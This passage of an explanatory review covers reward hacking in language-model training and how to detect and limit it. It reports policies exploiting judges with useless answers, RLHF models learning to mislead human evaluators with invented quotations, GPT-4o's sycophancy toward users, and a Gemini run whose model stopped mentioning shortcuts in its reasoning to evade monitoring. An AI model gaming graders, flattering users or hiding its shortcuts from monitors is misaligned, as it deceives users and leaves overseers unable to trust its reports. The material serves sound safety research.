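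Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. That is true if "effective" means that the resulting policy scores well with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. But the best-documented of these policies earned its high scores with useless answers, which suggests that it exploited weaknesses the two judges share. A small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also learns to overlook the same flaws, so a policy that fools the small judge also fools the large one. A judge trained only on the scores has different weaknesses, so tricks that work on it are more likely to fail on gpt-oss-120b. If this is right, the collapsing curves and the rising ones both come from reward hacking, which the reference judge penalized only in the first case. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers did not have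 people score the policies throughout training.

### False credit from a weak rubric grader

Mahmoud and colleagues studied graders that check answers against a rubric, which lets researchers see exactly where a grader gives credit it shouldn't. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions with two graders, and compared the graders' judgments with those of a reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

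Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, meaning those it had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated

false-credit rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

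With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine under the weak grader was almost the same when training started from larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The starting rate of 39% comes mostly from the weak grader's ordinary error. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. The panel judged that the policy met only about a quarter of the criteria, so, by a rough calculation, a third of the grader's credits were already wrong. Training added the rise from 39% to 65%. That rise could come from false credits becoming more common or from real improvements running out, and both seem to have happened. The share of the rubric that the whole panel credited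 rose from 25% to 38% by step 350 and slipped to 36% by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising.

Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper says the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. So a grader that was wrong about many of its new credits still left the policy better than it started on this measure, though stopping training halfway would have left it better still.

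The false credits came in three kinds of roughly equal size:

- The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a grader might pass an answer that lists two symptoms when the criterion requires three.
- The answer never made the required point, but the grader inferred it from context, or the answer made the point without a required reason or qualifier.
- The answer made a related point, or merely covered the right topic.

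The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, split among the types in nearly the same proportions. The exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern because they come from explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote and a smaller model sorted.

### Good grading of an incomplete rubric

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared, on 500 prompts, the medical policy trained with the strong grader and the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

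In the version without a rubric, the panel also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain most of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and the easiest way to include more is to write more. Answers grew from an average of about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 28% to 43%. The largest gain, from 26% to 60%, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share of criteria met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 52% to 50%. These criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight, so failing them reduced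 the reward only slightly.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. For example, if 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one false claim on average, and an answer with 60 has three.

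Whether that makes it a worse answer depends partly on the comparison instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric based the mark for factual correctness on the number of errors rather than the error rate, and said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who wanted thorough answers might have written it differently. The 78.4% therefore measures the panel's preference under a prompt that penalized the same behavior the rubric encouraged. Still, the loss of conciseness and relevance is large, and all three models separately preferred the original.

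The conflict was smaller with a more balanced rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same policy on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts with the rubric and 43% without it. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways. They did not retrain with different rubric weights, and they ran each training setup only once.

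The strong grader reduced the damage. In the comparisons without a rubric, the overall mark in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. A developer whose policy shows a low false-credit rate has therefore dealt with one cause of reward hacking but still needs to check whether the rubric omits anything important.

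### What a model-based reference can prove

Both experiments rely on language models to judge quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, where 100 is perfect. The strong training grader, gpt-oss-120b, was about as accurate by the experts' labels, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although a unanimous verdict from three companies' models is stronger evidence than a verdict from any one of them.

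The experts also labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained on these rubrics. As with the agreement figures in Liu and colleagues' study, good results on ordinary answers don't show how the panel performs on answers that training has shaped to pass. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out blind spots that the panel shares with the training graders.

A reference judge is more informative when it disagrees with the training judge than when it agrees. Suppose the reference judge's scores rise in 90% of training runs that really improve the policy, but also in 30% of runs that only hack the reward. If both kinds of run are equally common, the probability that the policy really improved is 75% when the scores rise and 12.5% when they fall. Suppose instead that the training judge learned its reasoning from the reference judge, and the reference judge's scores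 therefore rise in 80% of the runs that only hack the reward. The probability of real improvement when the scores rise is then 53%.

When the training judge's scores rise and the reference judge's fall, at least one judge must be wrong about the change, and reward hacking is the likely reason. When both rise, the strength of the evidence for improvement depends on how independent the reference judge is from the training judge. Using a model from another company helps, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b came from the same company, so the Arena-Hard result doesn't show how far the problem extends beyond one developer's models. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading the answers finally exposed the problem.

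### When people are the measure

People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

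For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one.

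The researchers trained one policy for the reading task on a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on one built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy got its reward for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a couple of simple ones. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but people's judgments got worse:

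| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people judged answers less accurately than a coin toss would after the policy was trained. If the policy was right about half the time, these figures imply that people accepted roughly 48% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so their approval had become slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

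Carelessness doesn't explain the change. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes whether they were judging the original model or the trained one. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup. When the researchers trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less.

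The trained reading policies made up more convincing quotations and contradicted themselves less often. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed them. One program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the reward based on the two easiest tests had correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. As with Liu and colleagues' judges, this close agreement did not keep the reward reliable during training.

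### A dispute about the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the reading result in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the story at all. For most questions, neither the policy nor its grader had the text needed to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

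The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full stories for both the policy and the reward model, and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% but did not fall as the reward rose. Cutting the stories therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but not everything about the original result. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people.

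A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

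The critics have the better case that the reading experiment doesn't represent ordinary training on human feedback, so it doesn't show that such training makes models misleading. But the human data still show what happens when graders reward answers they can't check, and a judge marking problems it can't solve is in the same position. The criticism affects the programming result less. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

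### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

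OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that these votes sometimes favor agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the votes, so they are a likely contributor but have not been shown to be the only cause.

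OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release were generally positive, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people also seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had supplied the new reward. If the model had learned in training to win votes by agreeing with people, this would have looked like a success in the trial.

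Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive figures, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had not specifically identified sycophancy, so it would have been hard to know how much weight to give their doubts. But those doubts were the only evidence in the account that didn't come from user approval or scores on existing tests.

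### A preference that spread

A year later, OpenAI reported in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that a reward had led its models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those mentions.

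To find out why its model used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" so often, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended this small, consistent bias in the grader, but training turned it into a noticeable habit.

The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality. Testing a model only on the kind of prompts where a grader supplied rewards can therefore miss part of the reward's effect. OpenAI also included some of the model's answers in the training examples for later models, which gave the habit another way to spread. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5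 had started training before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality off.

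## Limiting and detecting reward hacking

OpenAI had already started training its next model when it traced the goblin habit to a reward. Developers can act earlier by making a grader's score harder to exploit and by checking during training whether quality still rises with the score.

### Limits on how far outputs can move

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, with β setting its strength. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good and score 1, one in a million uses a trick that the grader scores 5, and the rest score 0. The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, gives these shares for the best policy:

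| β | Good answers | Trick answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 98.7% |

The penalty discourages both good and bad changes, so suppressing the trick also limits the improvement. The right penalty strength, β, depends on how highly the grader scores tricks that nobody has seen yet. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, none of the four strengths tested prevented policies from exploiting a judge that did not reason.

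Best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one from the same model. They prove that if the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection method by this measure. Too large an n can still lead to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that penalizes making answers more than a set number of times as likely. They prove that this variant's results don't get worse as n grows.

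A similar rule is to draw 1,000 answers and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. With the faulty grader described earlier, which adds a huge random amount to one score in 100, ordinary best-of-1,000 does not improve quality. Under the random rule, only about ten of the 100 top-scoring answers are there because of the fault, and the chosen answer's average quality is 1.62, slightly better than the 1.50 from best-of-16. The developer still needs some outputs of known quality to decide where to set the limit.

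### Several graders instead of one

Averaging several graders' scores cancels errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth 1.98. No number of judges can be worth more than two.

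They also give an upper limit on how much the score of the highest-scoring of K answers overstates its quality on average. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the limit is √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the error in the judges' average score. For 16 answers and judges with an error variance of 1, the limit is 2.35 with one judge, 1.82 with five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.05 with five independent judges.

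Judges with the same weakness agree when they are wrong, so developers who treat disagreement among judges as a warning of reward hacking can miss it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three judges all give an answer an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3 points.

Finding shared errors therefore requires an outside reference, and noise in that reference can look like a shared error. If a reference judge happens to underrate an answer by 2 points, all three judges will appear to overrate it by 2. Comparing the judges with two references whose errors are unrelated, such as a program and a held-out judge, can separate shared errors from noise in a reference.

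Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when the graders differed before fine-tuning than when only their fine-tuning varied. However, all the graders in an ensemble still shared some errors.

### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

A grader is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a small network that learns to predict a reward model's internal representation of an answer. They train it on ordinary answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the size of its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

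cautious score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)²

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The test used answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and the small network was trained only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Tasks | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
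|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder math | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score still lost 7.5 points from its peak.

The last column suggests that part of the gain comes from relying less on the reward model. It shows the results of using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This did best on both sets that the small network had not trained on, so the reward model was making the choices worse there. A developer who tries this method should include choosing the most familiar answer as a baseline. The penalty can't correct errors on familiar answers, such as a steady preference for length,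 and it counts against answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

### Changing the reward during training

If a fixed rubric always gives a bulleted summary credit for "well-organized", training reinforces the summary at every step, whatever the answer says. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Dropping criteria often removes an answer's lead if it depends on a single criterion, but not if the answer is better on many.

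The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Field and method | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
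| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric science run at its best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points higher than the average with dropout late in training. That score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of many noisy checkpoints, but probably not by ten points.

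Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved Claude's scores further. Neither version adds missing criteria, so dropout doesn't help when the rubric has no penalty for false claims.

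A developer can also update the grader as the policy changes. The most direct way is to have people label the policy's latest answers and retrain the grader on them, but doing this repeatedly is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a cheaper method called R2M. It gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each answer as an extra input, and retrains only the small part that turns these inputs into a score. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers, R2M raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% with one training algorithm. It raised the win rate on summaries by 6.3%.

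However, R2M gets its new training labels from the reward model itself. After each step, it labels the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model gives a flattering wrong answer a 6 and a correct one a 4, the update trains it to favor the flattering answer even more. A second part of the training objective pushes scores for the same prompt further apart, which makes the reward model more confident without giving it new evidence. R2M may help a reward model follow gradual changes in the policy's writing, but correcting a mistaken preference requires labels from another source.

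### Comparing checkpoints with a held-out panel

To stop at the right checkpoint, a developer needs a measure that doesn't feed into the reward. The developer can set aside a panel of strong graders, preferably from different model families than the training grader, and have them grade the policy's answers to the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts per field and graded a checkpoint every 25 steps. Grading only occasionally saves money, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

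Suppose a developer gets these average marks out of 100:

| Training step | Training grader | Held-out panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 100 | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| 200 | 61 | 51 | 10 |
| 300 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| 400 | 76 | 45 | 31 |

The developer should use the version saved at step 200. By then the difference between the graders had grown from 2 points to 10, but the panel's marks were still rising, so training was still helping. The one-point drop at step 300 could be noise. If the change in an answer's mark between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change over 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The developer therefore trains a little longer, sees a clear fall at step 400, and goes back to step 200. Step 300 scored about as well, but the panel detected no gain from the extra training, which gave the policy more time to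 learn tricks.

A strict panel works as well as a lenient one here because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias can't make one grader's marks fall while the other's rise. Errors that change with the policy's answers can cause that split or hide a decline, as probably happened with the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' study. People should therefore read a sample of answers from the checkpoints around the peak. The developer should also test the chosen version on new prompts, because its mark of 51 may be partly luck.

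### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no panel, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy answers when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

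gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without it. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric.

In the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's marks over training at between 0.91 and 0.97. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the grader's own scores kept rising until the end or close to it.

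The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but only two runs had a weak grader, and 100 steps is just four checkpoints. The gap also doesn't measure what a rubric leaves out. In medicine, with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers on most prompts when judging without the rubric. The gap is therefore an easy way to decide when to use a panel, but it doesn't replace one.

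### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector raised the alarm in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known bias in the reward. One judge scores the answer against a rubric, and another checks for a planted feature:

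reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the feature

The researchers planted four features, one at a time: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. They trained Qwen3 4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, an instruction-following set and HealthBench. They counted hacking as starting at the training step when the bonus for the feature had clearly raised the reward above the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

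Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It usually started sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good answers early in training. In the run that started at step 478, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about half as high among successful answers as among the rest. In the run that started at step 68, they were about equal. This makes sense because training on good answers also reinforces whatever else those answers contain. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests watching features that good answers often share, such as length. The run that started at step 478 also shows that a clean result at step 400 doesn't rule out hacking by step 500.

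Training on the HealthBench prompts with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the same prompts without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark could miss such damage. After training on the instruction-following prompts, the self-praising model had become worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias.

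Wang and colleagues used the testbed to evaluate a detector, an LLM agent that reads training logs, reports when hacking began and explains its conclusion. The logs contain only the step, prompt, answer and score, which a developer would normally have. Because the researchers know when hacking actually began, they can measure how early or late each report is. They can also check for false alarms using the two runs without hacking. Success on this test would be good evidence that a detector can find a single, visible habit. But real graders have several overlapping biases, and some tricks, such as a plausible false claim, are not obvious from the text.

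### When the monitoring signal becomes a training signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well. Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

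During that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

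If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement even though the problem had got worse.

The change also makes reasoning that doesn't mention hacking weaker evidence of an honest solution. If 10% of solutions were hacks at the start, and the reasoning for honest solutions never mentioned hacking, the chance that a solution was a hack when its reasoning didn't mention hacking would have risen from 1.2% to 5.0%.

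The passage Cheng quotes doesn't identify the grader, which could have been a program, a reward model or an LLM judge. The incentive would be similar with any of them. If the penalty depends on visible evidence of a shortcut, the model being trained can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. The result comes from one small run, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Even so, it supports Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can penalize shortcuts they find in the solutions and keep the reasoning for monitoring.

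The same reasoning applies to a held-out panel. Using its scores to choose among five checkpoints applies little optimization pressure, but choosing among hundreds of training runs amounts to best-of-n selection on those scores. The winner then needs to be checked by people or by graders that played no part in the choice. If the developer adds the panel's scores to the reward, the panel is no longer held out.
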